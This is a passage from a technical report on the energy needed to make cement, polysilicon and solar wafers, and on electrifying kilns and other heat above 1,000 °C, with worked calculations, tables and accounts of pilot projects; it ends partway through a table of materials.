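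By this estimate, cement made with calcined clay takes slightly more energy than India's fly ash cement, so it is mainly useful where fly ash and slag are scarce.

### Cements without a clinker kiln

Some binders are made without Portland clinker, the ordinary kind described so far. According to IRENA, geopolymers, calcium sulfoaluminate cements and magnesium-based binders are commercially viable in niche uses but need much more development before they can replace ordinary cement.

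A geopolymer hardens when a strong alkali reacts with slag, fly ash or calcined clay. Making sodium hydroxide takes about 2.5 MWh per tonne, so a tonne of binder containing 5% sodium hydroxide needs 0.13 MWh (0.45 GJ) for the alkali alone. Drying and grinding slag brings the total to roughly 1 GJ per tonne, a third of the energy for ordinary cement, but geopolymers compete for the same limited by-products. Calcium sulfoaluminate cement needs less limestone and a cooler kiln, but much more alumina, usually from bauxite.

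Electrochemical processes make lime without firing limestone. In one design, a cell splits water, and the acid that forms at the positive electrode dissolves limestone. Calcium hydroxide then collects near the negative electrode:

CaCO₃ + 2 H₂O → Ca(OH)₂ + H₂ + ½ O₂ + CO₂

Each calcium atom requires two electrons, so the 670 kg of calcium oxide in a tonne of clinker requires 640,000 ampere-hours of charge. At 2.5 volts that is 1.6 MWh, or 5.8 GJ, nearly twice the fuel energy a good kiln uses. The cell also produces 24 kg of hydrogen, which contains 2.9 GJ and could heat a kiln that turns the calcium hydroxide into clinker. Feeding the hydrogen back to the positive electrode instead avoids splitting water and could lower the voltage to about 1 volt, reducing the electricity needed to 0.6 MWh per tonne.

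Mixing the calcium hydroxide with a reactive mineral such as calcined clay also saves energy, because the mixture hardens without a kiln. These energy figures are calculated from the chemistry and assumed voltages, and they exclude the power a working plant would need to pump, filter and dry the product. By the mid-2020s, Sublime Systems, an American company developing electrochemical cement, had a pilot plant that could make about 250 tonnes a year, equal to an hour or two of clinker production at an ordinary kiln.

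Rocks such as basalt contain calcium bound to silica instead of carbon dioxide. Freeing lime from calcium silicate takes 89 kilojoules per mole in theory, half as much as from limestone. But basalt contains only about 10% calcium oxide, so the lime for a tonne of clinker takes nearly 7 tonnes of rock, and grinding that rock to 0.1 mm would use about 85 kWh. The process also has to dissolve the rock in acid and regenerate the acid, which could easily take more energy than replacing limestone saves.

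## Silicon for solar cells and chips

Making a tonne of polysilicon, the purified silicon used for solar and chip wafers, takes about 300 GJ of delivered energy. That is a hundred times as much as a tonne of cement takes and more than three times as much as a tonne of aluminum. About a quarter of the energy is used to extract silicon from quartz, and the rest to remove impurities. In theory, removing the impurities needs almost no energy, because the process starts and ends with solid silicon.

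### From quartz to impure silicon

Workers load lumps of quartz with coal, charcoal and wood chips into a submerged arc furnace. Carbon electrodes reach down into the charge, and arcs at their tips heat the bottom of the furnace to about 2,000 °C. The overall reaction is

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

Making silicon by reacting silica with carbon absorbs 690 kilojoules per mole of silicon, or 6.8 kWh per kilogram. Furnaces typically use 11 to 13 kWh of electricity per kilogram. Part of the excess leaves with hot silicon monoxide, a gas that is an intermediate in the reaction. Some of this gas escapes through the top of the furnace and burns to a fine silica dust, which carries away a tenth or more of the silicon. The charge also contains about 1 kg of carbon per kilogram of silicon, which would release 33 MJ if burned. Figures for electricity alone leave out this energy.

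The product is metallurgical-grade silicon, which is 98.5 to 99.5% pure according to *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE. This is pure enough for aluminum alloys, but solar cells need silicon with impurities only at the level of parts per billion.

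### Purifying silicon as a gas

Silicon is hard to distill because it boils above 3,000 °C. Plants therefore turn it into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C, by blowing hydrogen chloride through powdered silicon at about 300 °C:

Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

About a tenth of the silicon becomes silicon tetrachloride (SiCl₄) instead, which boils at 57 °C. Distillation columns separate the two and remove the chlorides of boron, phosphorus and metals. Solar-grade silicon usually needs three rounds of distillation.

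The pure vapor then goes with hydrogen into a Siemens reactor, a cooled steel bell containing thin silicon rods. An electric current heats the rods to about 1,100 °C, and silicon deposits on them until they are 15 to 18 cm thick:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3 HCl

This is the reverse of the reaction that made the trichlorosilane, and it absorbs only 2.2 kWh per kilogram of silicon, but the reactors used an average of 41.5 kWh per kilogram in 2024, according to *中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）*, the yearly roadmap of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) (刘, 江 and colleagues, 2025). The rods radiate heat to the cold walls for days while the silicon builds up by a millimeter or two an hour, so the loss per kilogram depends mainly on how fast they grow. Larger reactors also lose less heat per kilogram, because the rods in the middle are surrounded by other hot rods instead of cold steel.

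Much of the trichlorosilane turns into silicon tetrachloride in the reactor. Plants convert it back with hydrogen and fresh metallurgical silicon, which takes another 3.5 kWh per kilogram of polysilicon:

3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂ + Si → 4 SiHCl₃

The whole plant uses 54.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon, which leaves 9.5 kWh for making hydrogen, recovering gases and other steps. Distillation runs mostly on waste heat from the reactors. Plants reuse about 82% of that heat and buy an average of 7.7 kg of steam per kilogram, though some buy none.

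CPIA bases these averages on questionnaires, site visits and expert meetings, mostly with the leading manufacturers, so smaller and older plants may be less efficient. The averages cover only the Siemens process.

### Granules from a fluidized bed

The other route first turns trichlorosilane into silane, a gas that breaks down at about 700 °C:

4 SiHCl₃ → SiH₄ + 3 SiCl₄

SiH₄ → Si + 2 H₂

Silane and hydrogen blow upward through a bed of small silicon grains, keeping them afloat while silicon deposits on them and makes them grow. The grains have a far larger surface area than rods, and the reactor runs continuously at a lower temperature, so it loses less heat per kilogram of silicon.

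刘 and colleagues put the electricity use of this route at 55 to 68% below that of the Siemens process, or 17 to 25 kWh per kilogram. But it takes about three times as much purchased steam. Counting steam at 2.8 MJ per kilogram gives the delivered energy for both routes:

| Route | Electricity, kWh per kg | Steam, kWh per kg | Total, kWh per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens reactor | 54.5 | 6 | 60 |
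| Fluidized bed | 17–25 | 18 | 35–43 |

The fluidized bed therefore saves 30 to 40% of the delivered energy, a much smaller percentage than it saves in electricity alone. If an industrial base made its steam with electric boilers, all the energy in the last column would have to be supplied as electricity.

The same confusion appears in press coverage of China's new energy limits. *New national standards for China's PV sector set to phase out sub-630W* (Xiao, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Siemens plants may use at most 6.4 kg of coal equivalent per kilogram of polysilicon, and fluidized-bed plants 5 kg. These values come from a draft of the standard. A kilogram of coal equivalent is 8.14 kWh, so the Siemens limit is 52 kWh per kilogram of polysilicon, including steam. A plant that buys an average amount of steam could use at most 46 kWh of electricity per kilogram.

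Xiao gives 13.8 kWh per kilogram as the total energy the producer GCL uses to make its granules, far below the strictest grade's limit of 3.6 kg of coal equivalent (29 kWh). The 13.8 kWh almost certainly covers only electricity. Adding the route's average steam use would bring it to about 32 kWh, slightly above that limit.

Granules made up 14.4% of China's polysilicon in 2024. Wafer makers have been slow to adopt them, partly because granules tend to carry more dust and hydrogen into the melt. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), an article on an international industry roadmap, gives granules' world share as 15% in 2025, with a forecast of about 28% within a decade.

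### Pulling and sawing the crystal

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, and solar cells work better when the whole wafer is one crystal. In the Czochralski method, growers melt polysilicon in a quartz crucible at a little over 1,414 °C, touch a small seed crystal to the surface and slowly draw it upward while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same crystal pattern and forms a long cylinder, which machines trim to a square ingot.

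Freezing also purifies the silicon, because most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid. The iron concentration in the solid is roughly a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt, while the figure is about 35% for phosphorus and 80% for boron. Pulling a crystal therefore removes metals very well but removes little boron, so distillation has to remove the boron beforehand.

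Heating and melting silicon takes only 0.8 kWh per kilogram, but pulling and squaring an ingot took an average of 22.3 kWh per kilogram in 2024. The furnace has to keep the silicon molten for days while heat escapes through the insulation. Growers refill the crucible while it is hot, which spreads the energy used for heating up over more silicon. One crucible handled about 3,700 kg of silicon in 2024, up from 3,300 kg a year earlier. A kilogram of squared ingot takes 1.06 kg of polysilicon, even though growers remelt the trimmings.

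Saws with many loops of thin, diamond-coated wire then cut the ingot into wafers. For TOPCon cells, which had 71% of the market in 2024, the wafers average 130 microns thick, and a kilogram of ingot yields 69 wafers 182 mm square. Each weighs 10.0 grams, so 31% of the ingot is lost, equal to a layer of 58 microns per wafer. This is more than the 33 to 35 micron width of the wire core because the diamond grit widens the cut and some wafers break.

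Growing wafers directly, without sawing, would save most of this silicon. According to PV Tech, the industry roadmap projects that such wafers will enter the market around 2033 and stay below 1% of it through 2036.

### Electricity per wafer and per watt

Working backward from a wafer's share of the ingot gives the electricity used to make it. Making a kilogram of polysilicon takes 1.07 kg of metallurgical silicon.

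1,000 / 69 = 14.5 grams of ingot

14.5 × 1.06 = 15.4 grams of polysilicon

15.4 × 1.07 = 16.4 grams of metallurgical silicon

The electricity for each step in the table is the mass multiplied by the electricity used per kilogram, assumed to be 12 kWh for the arc furnace. Sawing uses 0.079 kWh per wafer.

| Step | Silicon per wafer, grams | kWh per kg | kWh per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 16.4 | 12 | 0.20 |
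| Purification and deposition | 15.4 | 54.5 | 0.84 |
| Pulling and squaring | 14.5 | 22.3 | 0.32 |
| Sawing | 10.0 | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 1.44 |

A kilogram of wafers therefore takes 1.44 / 0.0100 = 144 kWh of electricity, 2.6 times the 54.5 kWh for a kilogram of polysilicon. Multiplying the mass of silicon in a solar panel by the polysilicon figure leaves out more than half of the electricity used to make the wafers.

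Manufacturers rate cells under light of 1,000 watts per square meter, and the average TOPCon cell converts 25.4% of it:

0.182² × 1,000 × 0.254 = 8.4 watts

15.4 / 8.4 = 1.83 grams of polysilicon per watt

1.44 / 8.4 = 0.17 kWh per watt

Steam and the carbon in the arc furnace add about 0.1 MJ (0.03 kWh) of heat per watt. The cell factory then dopes, coats and prints the wafer. The next table repeats the calculation for the three main cell types in 2024 and adds the factory's electricity. It assumes that sawing takes the same electricity per wafer for all three. PERC is the older design that TOPCon is replacing, and heterojunction cells combine crystalline silicon with thin layers of non-crystalline silicon.

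| Cell | Wafer, microns | Efficiency | Polysilicon, grams per watt | Wafer, kWh per watt | Cell factory, kWh per watt | Total, kWh per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERC | 150 | 23.5% | 2.23 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| TOPCon | 130 | 25.4% | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Heterojunction | 110 | 25.6% | 1.62 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Assembling the cells into modules takes another 0.013 kWh per watt, and a complete solar plant also needs glass, frames, mounts and cables.

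National totals suggest that silicon use could be somewhat higher than in the table. In 2024 China made 1.82 million tonnes of polysilicon and 753 GW of wafers, or 2.4 grams per watt, compared with about 1.9 when the table is weighted by wafer type. Some of the extra polysilicon probably went into stock, since factories were making more than they could sell, and some must have been too impure for wafers. If wafer makers had used all of it, the electricity used for the wafer would be about a quarter higher than in the table.

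### How much further can it fall?

刘 and colleagues expect plants to use 49 kWh per kilogram of polysilicon in 2030. pv magazine's *Vietnam more cost-competitive than India in cell, PV module production, says IRENA* (2026) reports a similar forecast from IRENA, which expects electricity use to fall 6% between 2025 and 2030 for polysilicon and by the same percentage for ingots and wafers. The forecasts differ more for cell factories, where IRENA expects electricity use to fall 25%, while the Chinese roadmap expects a fall of about 10% for TOPCon between 2024 and 2030.

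The article also gives 0.025 kWh per module for assembly, which can't be right, because assembling a 593-watt module takes about 8 kWh at the Chinese average. The intended unit was probably kWh per watt, but even then the figure would be about twice the Chinese average.

Using less silicon should save more energy than improving reactors. The international roadmap projects that 182 mm wafers will need 1.27 grams of polysilicon per watt within ten years, through thinner wafers, finer cutting wire and more efficient cells. At today's energy use per kilogram, that would cut the electricity needed to make the wafer from 0.17 to about 0.12 kWh per watt. But wafer thickness also depends on the price of silicon. TOPCon wafers got 5 microns thicker in 2024 because cheap polysilicon gave manufacturers less reason to save it.

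### Figures from the 2000s

The most persistent old value for polysilicon is 150 kWh per kilogram. It applies to chip-grade production at the German company Wacker in 2002, but a 2012 life-cycle inventory of solar power still listed it. Brailovsky and colleagues include it in their tables but label it obsolete. They estimate that solar-grade silicon took about 100 kWh per kilogram in 2002, but this estimate is weak because they fitted a straight line to values for 2018 to 2030, some of them forecasts, and extended it back 16 years.

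The data since 2018 are more reliable. Average electricity use in China fell from 71 kWh per kilogram in 2018 to 66.5 in 2020 and 54.5 in 2024. *光伏业“十五五”求变* (张, 2026) reports, from CPIA figures, that electricity use fell by 21% and steam use by 62% in the five years to 2025. A 21% fall from the 2020 average gives about 52.5 kWh per kilogram in 2025. CPIA's series covers Siemens plants, so the decline must have come from improvements at those plants, although Brailovsky and colleagues credit part of it to the spread of fluidized beds.

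Inventories from the 2000s commonly assumed about 110 kWh per kilogram for solar-grade polysilicon and 85 kWh for pulling the crystal, and studies that reuse old inventories repeat these values. For a current TOPCon wafer, these values give 0.38 kWh per watt instead of 0.17.

Using old wafer data makes the error much larger. A typical wafer of the mid-2000s was about 240 microns thick, lost another 200 microns of silicon to sawing, and made a cell about 15% efficient. That is 6.8 grams of silicon per watt, or roughly 10 grams including losses in making the ingot. With the old energy values, the wafer took about 2 kWh per watt, twelve times as much as now. Since then, silicon use per watt has fallen by a factor of 5.5 and energy use per kilogram by a factor of 2.2. Claims that solar panels take many years to generate the energy used to make them usually rest on data this old.

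### Why chip-grade silicon takes more energy

Impurities that a solar cell tolerates can ruin a transistor. Phosphorus, arsenic and antimony add free electrons to silicon, which changes how well it conducts. Brailovsky and colleagues give a limit of 2.5 × 10¹⁴ atoms per cubic centimeter for these elements in solar-grade silicon, or about 5 atoms per billion. The Chinese standard for the best electronic grade allows 1.5 × 10¹², or 0.03 per billion. The gap is smaller for metals, and the lowest electronic grade allows more metal than solar grade does.

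Chip-grade trichlorosilane goes through five rounds of distillation instead of three, but waste heat covers the extra work. The main cost comes in the Siemens reactor. To get smooth, even rods, operators use a leaner gas mixture and let the rods grow at 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9 mm. The rods lose heat for almost twice as long, so the reactor's electricity rises in proportion:

35 × 1.9 / 1.0 = 66 kWh per kilogram

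Adding 25 kWh for the rest of the plant and 1 kWh for etching the surface clean gives 92 kWh per kilogram.

Two other methods in the study give higher results. One adds the 50 kWh gap between chip-grade and solar-grade silicon in 2002 to the solar figure for 2023. This gives 110 kWh per kilogram, but assumes that the gap never changed. The other starts from the total electricity use and estimated output of Wacker and the American producer Hemlock. Both companies also make solar-grade silicon, so the study assumes 60 kWh per kilogram for that part and assigns the rest of the electricity to chip-grade silicon. This gives 124 to 166 kWh, or 102 to 124 kWh if a tenth of the electricity went to other products, though the true share isn't known outside the companies.

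The study puts electricity use at 92 to 124 kWh per kilogram, roughly twice the Chinese solar average, and up to 200 kWh for special products. Wacker commissioned the study and would benefit if buyers and regulators attributed its high electricity use to purity rather than older plants. The physical argument about slow growth holds regardless of Wacker's interest, and best supports the lower end of the range.

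Some chips, especially those that switch high voltages, need purer crystals than the Czochralski method can make. In that method, the quartz crucible slowly dissolves and adds oxygen to the melt. The float-zone method uses no crucible. Instead, a ring-shaped coil melts a narrow band of a polysilicon rod, and as the band moves along the rod it carries impurities toward one end. A single pass cuts the phosphorus at the starting end to about 35% of its original level. Each further pass removes more, but uses electricity to melt the rod again.

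Rejected silicon also adds to the energy per kilogram. Chip-wafer makers discard the ends of the ingot and any section whose oxygen content or resistance falls outside a narrow range. They also start with much thicker wafers, about 775 microns for the standard 300 mm disc, and then grind, etch and polish the surfaces.

### The wafer's share of a finished chip

A 300 mm wafer weighs 128 grams. Suppose that 40% of the polysilicon ends up in finished wafers and that the polysilicon took 110 kWh per kilogram:

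0.128 / 0.40 × 110 = 35 kWh per wafer

The arc furnace adds about 4 kWh, and pulling, slicing and polishing might add 20 kWh, for a total of roughly 60 kWh. That is about 470 kWh per kilogram of wafer, more than three times the solar figure.

The chip factory, however, uses roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kWh to turn that wafer into advanced processors or memory. The wafer spends two to three months going through hundreds of steps that deposit, pattern and etch thin layers. Vacuum pumps, plasma tools and lasers draw power, and the factory filters and cools its air and purifies its water around the clock. The silicon therefore accounts for only about 3 to 6% of the electricity in a finished wafer, and doubling the polysilicon figure to 220 kWh per kilogram would raise that to at most 10%. Defective chips don't change the share much, since each one wastes the factory's energy along with the silicon's.

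## Replacing fuel with electricity above 1,000 °C

Electricity already supplies the heat for smelting aluminum, melting scrap and making silicon. Five other steps heat material to roughly 1,000 °C or more, and plants still mostly burn fuel for them. The glass figures below are typical values.

| Step | Material temperature, °C | Thermodynamic minimum, GJ per tonne | Fuel in an efficient plant, GJ per tonne |
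|---|---|---|---|
| Firing clinker | 1,450 | 1.75 | 3.1–3.3 |
| Burning limestone to lime | 900–1,100 | 3.2 | 3.2–4.2 |
| Melting glass | 1,500–1,600 | 2.7 | 4–6 |
| Reheating steel for rolling | 1,200 | 0.8 | 1.35 |
| Calcining alumina | 1,000 | 1.8 | 3 |

At today's output, clinker takes more fuel than the other four combined. The lime figure comes from Cementa (2018), a Swedish cement maker that studied electric kilns with the power company Vattenfall. The best lime kilns use so close to the minimum energy that switching to electricity would save very little.

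### Why heat pumps do not help

A heat pump moves heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, so it can deliver several units of heat for each unit of electricity. The most it can deliver depends on the two temperatures, counted from absolute zero:

units of heat per unit of electricity = T(hot) / (T(hot) − T(cold))

For a kiln at 1,450 °C (1,723 K) and outside air at 25 °C (298 K):

1,723 / (1,723 − 298) = 1.21

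At 1,450 °C, even an ideal heat pump would use only 17% less electricity than a resistance heater, and friction and heat leaks would cancel most of that saving. No compressor in use today can deliver heat at that temperature. Heat pumps suit low-temperature steps, such as drying raw materials. At 100 °C, an ideal heat pump delivers 5 units of heat per unit of electricity, and real machines deliver about half that.

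Above 1,000 °C, then, a unit of heat takes about a unit of electricity. Burning hydrogen from an electrolyzer takes about 1.5 units.

### Ways of making the heat

The table gives typical values from industrial practice, except for the plasma temperatures, which come from Cementa, and the last row, which comes from Coolbrook, the Finnish company developing the machine. Efficiency is the share of the electricity that ends up as heat in the material or, for torches and rotating heaters, in the gas.

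| Method | Temperature, °C | Power density | Efficiency | What wears out | Largest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance elements | 1,425 (metal), 1,850 (ceramic) | 10–50 kW per m² of wall | 80–95% | elements, after months to years | several MW |
| Current through molten glass | 1,600 | set by the depth of the melt | 75–85% | electrodes and lining, after years | about 10 MW |
| Induction in metal | 1,700 | 0.6 MW per tonne | 60–70% | lining, after weeks to months | about 40 MW |
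| Microwaves | 1,400 in laboratories | set by how well the material absorbs | 50–70% | microwave tubes, after about a year | 0.1 MW per tube |
| Plasma torch | 3,000–5,000 | several MW from one torch | 80–90% | electrodes, after hundreds of hours | 5–10 MW |
| Arc furnace | several thousand in the arc | 1 MW per tonne | 60–65% | 1–2 kg of electrode per tonne of steel | over 150 MW |
| Rotating gas heater | over 1,000 shown, 1,700 claimed | similar to a gas turbine | about 90% | blades, life unproven | pilot |

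**Resistance elements** work like the wire in a toaster. They waste little energy, but near 1,000 °C their heat reaches the material mostly by radiation. A steel wall at 1,050 °C could radiate at most 66 kW per square meter to limestone powder at 900 °C, and about 46 kW in practice because neither surface absorbs perfectly. Decomposing the limestone for 125 tonnes of clinker an hour takes 74 MW, so the plant would need 1,600 square meters of hot wall. A hotter wall would transfer more heat, but metal elements last only about a third as long for each extra 100 °C.

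Resistance elements can also heat a stream of gas, which then heats the powder. Cementa reports that these heaters reach 1,100 to 1,200 °C. Limestone in nearly pure carbon dioxide decomposes at about 900 °C, so gas at 1,200 °C can give up only 300 °C of its heat. Each tonne of carbon dioxide holds 1.3 MJ per degree, and a tonne of clinker needs 2,130 MJ for this step:

2,130 / (1.3 × 300) = 5.5 tonnes of gas

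A fuel-fired kiln gives off only about 2 tonnes of exhaust per tonne of clinker, so this much gas would need far larger cyclones and fans. A supplier's design for Cementa avoided this by adding a hydrogen flame. It needed 101 MW for the heaters and 50 MW to make the hydrogen, together about twice the 74 MW that the reaction absorbs.

**Passing current through the material** heats it directly, without heating a wall. Molten glass conducts electricity, so glassmakers put molybdenum electrodes into it. An all-electric furnace needs about 0.9 MWh (3.2 GJ) per tonne of glass. Most of these furnaces make no more than a few hundred tonnes a day, while large window-glass furnaces make 600 tonnes or more.

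**Induction** heats a metal by using a coil to create currents inside it, and it suits steel reheating. At 65% efficiency, bringing a slab to 1,200 °C takes about 0.34 MWh (1.2 GJ) per tonne, a little less than the fuel used now. Induction works poorly on materials that barely conduct electricity. Cementa heated 25 kg of cement raw meal in a 90 kW induction furnace for three hours. The meal warmed by 100 °C, which takes about 0.7 kWh, but the furnace used 19.8 kWh, so only about 4% of the electricity heated the meal. Putting a graphite rod in the middle to pick up the current raised the efficiency to only about 18%.

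**Microwaves** heat the inside of a material directly. Laboratories have made clinker with them since the early 1980s, and in some trials the clinker formed about 100 °C below the usual temperature. Raw meal absorbs microwaves poorly when cold, so researchers often preheat it in an ordinary furnace. Scaling up is harder, because supplying 74 MW would take more than 700 tubes of 100 kW each, running at 915 MHz, a frequency that European rules do not generally allow for this use.

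**Plasma torches** heat gas by blowing it through an electric arc between two water-cooled electrodes. They can easily reach the temperatures needed to make clinker, and operators would have to dilute the gas with cooler carbon dioxide to use it in a calciner. Cementa used a 300 kW torch to make clinker in a small batch kiln. The clinker had the right minerals but contained 5.2% unreacted lime, compared with 1.6% in factory clinker, partly because the raw mix contained too much lime.

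Electric arcs deliver the most power, but they work best when the material being heated conducts electricity, as scrap metal does. A powder that releases gas as it heats would tend to blow out of the furnace.

**Rotating heaters** reverse a gas turbine. A motor spins blades that speed the gas up, and the gas heats up when it slows down again. Stopping a stream of air that moves at 700 meters per second warms it by about 210 °C:

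700² / 2 = 245 kJ per kilogram

245 / 1.15 = 213 °C

Gas therefore has to pass the blades several times to get above 1,000 °C. By the calculation used for resistance heaters, a calciner needs 16 tonnes of gas at 1,000 °C for each tonne of clinker, but only 2 tonnes at 1,700 °C.

### A 3,000-tonne kiln in megawatts

A kiln that makes 3,000 tonnes of clinker a day makes 125 tonnes an hour. At 3.2 GJ of fuel per tonne, the middle of the range for a new plant, it burns

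125 × 3.2 / 3.6 = 111 MW

Some of that heat goes up the chimney with nitrogen from the air and gas from the fuel. Cementa calculated that heating raw meal without burning anything cuts the volume of gas by more than 70%. The gas that is left is 99.5% carbon dioxide, compared with 25% in a coal-fired kiln, which makes it much easier to capture. In the Indian kiln described earlier, the exhaust carried off 469 MJ per tonne of clinker. If the remaining gas leaves at the same temperature, the saving is

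0.70 × 469 = 328 MJ per tonne, or 11 MW

This brings the demand down to 100 MW. Getting that low would be hard in a real plant, which also uses the exhaust to preheat and dry the raw meal. The carbon dioxide from the limestone alone could warm the meal by less than 300 °C. The rest of the preheating would have to come from the clinker cooler's hot air, which a fuel-fired kiln uses for combustion.

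The next table compares this estimate with Cementa's designs for a plant of the same size.

| Design | GJ per tonne of clinker | MW |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-fired kiln | 3.2 | 111 |
| Electric, after the flue-gas saving | 2.9 | 100 |
| Plasma torches in calciner and kiln | 4.6 | 160 |
| The same, with warmer gas fed to the torches | 4.4 | 153 |
| Electrically heated tubes for calcining, plasma in the kiln | 3.3 | 115 |

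The plasma design uses more energy than burning fuel because the torches lose heat to their cooling water and some of the hot air from the cooler goes unused. Both plasma figures assume dry raw meal and no air leaking in, so they are probably optimistic for that layout, though the engineers had not yet tried to optimize it. The 3.3 GJ for heated tubes is a preliminary figure for a plant that nobody has built.

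For planning an industrial base, 115 MW is a reasonable target for the kiln's power demand, and 160 MW is a cautious assumption. Running the kiln on solar power would take 460 to 640 MW of panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output. Making all of the world's clinker at 3.3 GJ per tonne would take about 2,500 TWh a year, about a twelfth of the world's electricity.

Electrifying a single plant can also overload its local grid. Electrifying Cementa's largest works, at Slite on the Baltic island of Gotland, would add 260 MW of demand, equal to the whole capacity of the existing cable to the mainland. On calm days the island would have to import about 400 MW, no matter how many wind turbines it had.

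Cost is the other obstacle. At Cementa's assumed electricity price of €40 per MWh, plasma heating costs about €36 per tonne of cement, compared with €4.20 for fuel in an ordinary plant that burns mostly waste. With carbon capture included, the production cost roughly doubled in the study.

### Pilots for calcining

Calcining limestone for cement is easier to electrify than forming clinker because it needs about 900 °C instead of 1,450 °C. In Cementa's plasma design, the rotary kiln, where the clinker forms, uses less than 15% of the energy supplied.

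Leilac, a project led by the Australian company Calix, drops powdered limestone down a tall steel tube and heats the tube from outside. The European Commission says the key is to separate the heat source from the raw material, which keeps the carbon dioxide from the limestone pure. The first pilot was designed for 10 tonnes of raw meal an hour, enough for about 155 tonnes of clinker a day, or 5% of the output of the kiln in the example. The pilot burns natural gas, but electric elements could replace the burners.

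The next unit should be about four times as large. According to Global Cement's *Leilac and Heidelberg Materials form joint venture for Leilac-2 plant* (2024), it is to capture up to 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at a cement works in Ennigerloh, Germany. The partners planned to start building in 2025 and commission the plant in mid-2026.

Global Cement reports that Calix also has a US$10 million Australian grant for an electric calciner that would capture up to 20,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Making about 25,000 tonnes of lime releases that much. The reaction alone would draw nearly 3 MW, well short of the 74 MW for a 3,000-tonne-a-day kiln.

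Coolbrook tested its rotating heater at a pilot site in Geleen, in the Netherlands. The company says the first phase showed a way to reach temperatures suitable for cement (Global Cement, *Coolbrook completes RotoDynamic Heater pilot test*). Hebden reports in *Coolbrook primed for industry use after RotoDynamic Heater pilot tests* that the gas exceeded 1,000 °C. The developers say the machine can reach 1,700 °C (Majid, *Engineers deploy ‘first-of-its-kind’ electrified heating system for cement works*), but they have yet to show this in a cement plant.

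Adani Cement placed the first order for the heater in November 2025, for its Boyareddypalli works in India. The companies describe it as the first commercial deployment (Global Cement, 2025). Delivery began in 2026, with the engineering company ABB supplying motors and controls. The heater will dry waste-derived fuels so that the plant can burn more of them instead of fossil fuel (International Cement Review, *Coolbrook and ABB advance Adani Cement electrification project*). It will not fire the kiln. The partners expect the project to avoid 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as burning coal continuously at 20 MW would emit. The project will test whether the heater's blades last, but not whether the heater can calcine limestone.

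### Pilots for clinker

After Cementa's study, Vattenfall announced in 2019 that the partners would look into building a pilot plant. Research on heat transfer continued at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg until 2024.

SaltX, another Swedish company, has since gone further with plasma. Working with the cement maker Holcim at Hofors, it calcined about 20 tonnes of raw meal in each of several test periods in 2026, and reported good results from the first. Twenty tonnes of meal is enough for about 13 tonnes of clinker, which the kiln in the example makes in six minutes. In April, SaltX announced that it had fired some of the calcined meal in a new electric reactor and repeatedly made Portland-quality clinker. Holcim confirmed that the clinker met industrial standards. The announcement does not give the electricity used per tonne.

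The two companies want a fully electric pilot plant by 2028, and ZKG's *SALTX TECHNOLOGY* describes it as Europe's first fully electrified cement plant. A three-year demonstration of the reactor, starting in autumn 2026, has a budget of only 45 million kronor ($4.7 million), according to International Cement Review's *SaltX, Holcim and Paebbl launch circular cement demonstration project*. In November 2026 Holcim ordered the next phase of the sintering work (SaltX, 2026). Stanford University researchers have also developed a plasma process for clinker, described in International Cement Review's *Stanford develops plasma heating process for low-carbon cement* (2026). None of these projects had run an electric clinker kiln at commercial scale by late 2026.

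### What usually goes wrong

A coal flame heats clinker mostly by radiation from glowing fuel and ash particles. Hot air contains no such particles, and its nitrogen and oxygen radiate almost no heat. Carbon dioxide radiates, but only at certain wavelengths. A plasma jet can therefore be much hotter than a flame and still heat the clinker more slowly, while most of its energy leaves with the gas. Chalmers measured the difference by comparing plasma with a propane-type gas flame in a rotating test furnace. Possible remedies include a longer kiln, dust added to the gas, or a differently shaped reactor, which SaltX has chosen.

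Cement raw meal contains potassium, sulfur and chlorine, which vaporize in the hot zone and condense on cooler surfaces. There they can attack the thin oxide layer that protects metal heating elements, and powder sticks to the deposits and insulates the wall. An outer tube protects the elements but adds another barrier to heat. Calcining in pure carbon dioxide makes sticking worse, because the powder has to be hotter to decompose than it does in ordinary kiln gas.

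Much of the benefit of electric heating depends on keeping air out of the carbon dioxide. A rotary kiln has sliding seals at both ends, and cold air that leaks through them dilutes the gas and also has to be heated.

A hot kiln that stops turning sags under its own weight, so cement plants keep a backup engine to turn it slowly during a power cut. If the heating also fails, powder drops out of the gas and can block the calciner, and the brick lining may crack as it cools. Metal heating elements become brittle after long service and often break during a shutdown. All-electric glass furnaces are harder to restart because cold glass does not conduct electricity, so operators need burners.

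Storing heat is one way to run a solar-powered kiln at night. Canary Media's *In a first, cement giant to tap thermal batteries for cleaner heat* reports that Holcim will install two thermal batteries from the American company Electrified Thermal Solutions. The batteries heat bricks by passing current through them, then blow gas past the bricks. A kiln that draws 115 MW would need 1.4 GWh for 12 hours without sun. Bricks that hold 1.1 MJ per tonne for each degree store 0.77 GJ per tonne between 1,000 and 1,700 °C, so the kiln would need about 6,500 tonnes of them. The gas leaving the bricks would also get cooler as the night went on, so each tonne of gas would decompose less limestone while the plant had no other source of heat.

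## Adding up the energy in a solar plant and in machines

The table lists the energy an efficient plant uses to make a tonne of each material. The steel rows include hot rolling. The totals include the carbon that aluminum smelters and silicon furnaces consume, because the steel figures include coke, which does the same job in a blast furnace.

| Material and route | Final energy, GJ per tonne | Electricity within it, MWh | All-electric plant, MWh per tonne | Thermodynamic minimum, GJ per tonne | Recycled, GJ per tonne |
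|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, blast furnace | 17 | 0.3 | not possible | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Steel, natural gas, no scrap | 19 | 0.9 | not possible | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Steel, hydrogen | 18 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Aluminum | 87 | 14.4 | 22 | 33 | 3.5 |
| Copper from 0.6% ore | 42 | 6.3 | 9.6 | below zero | 2–4 |
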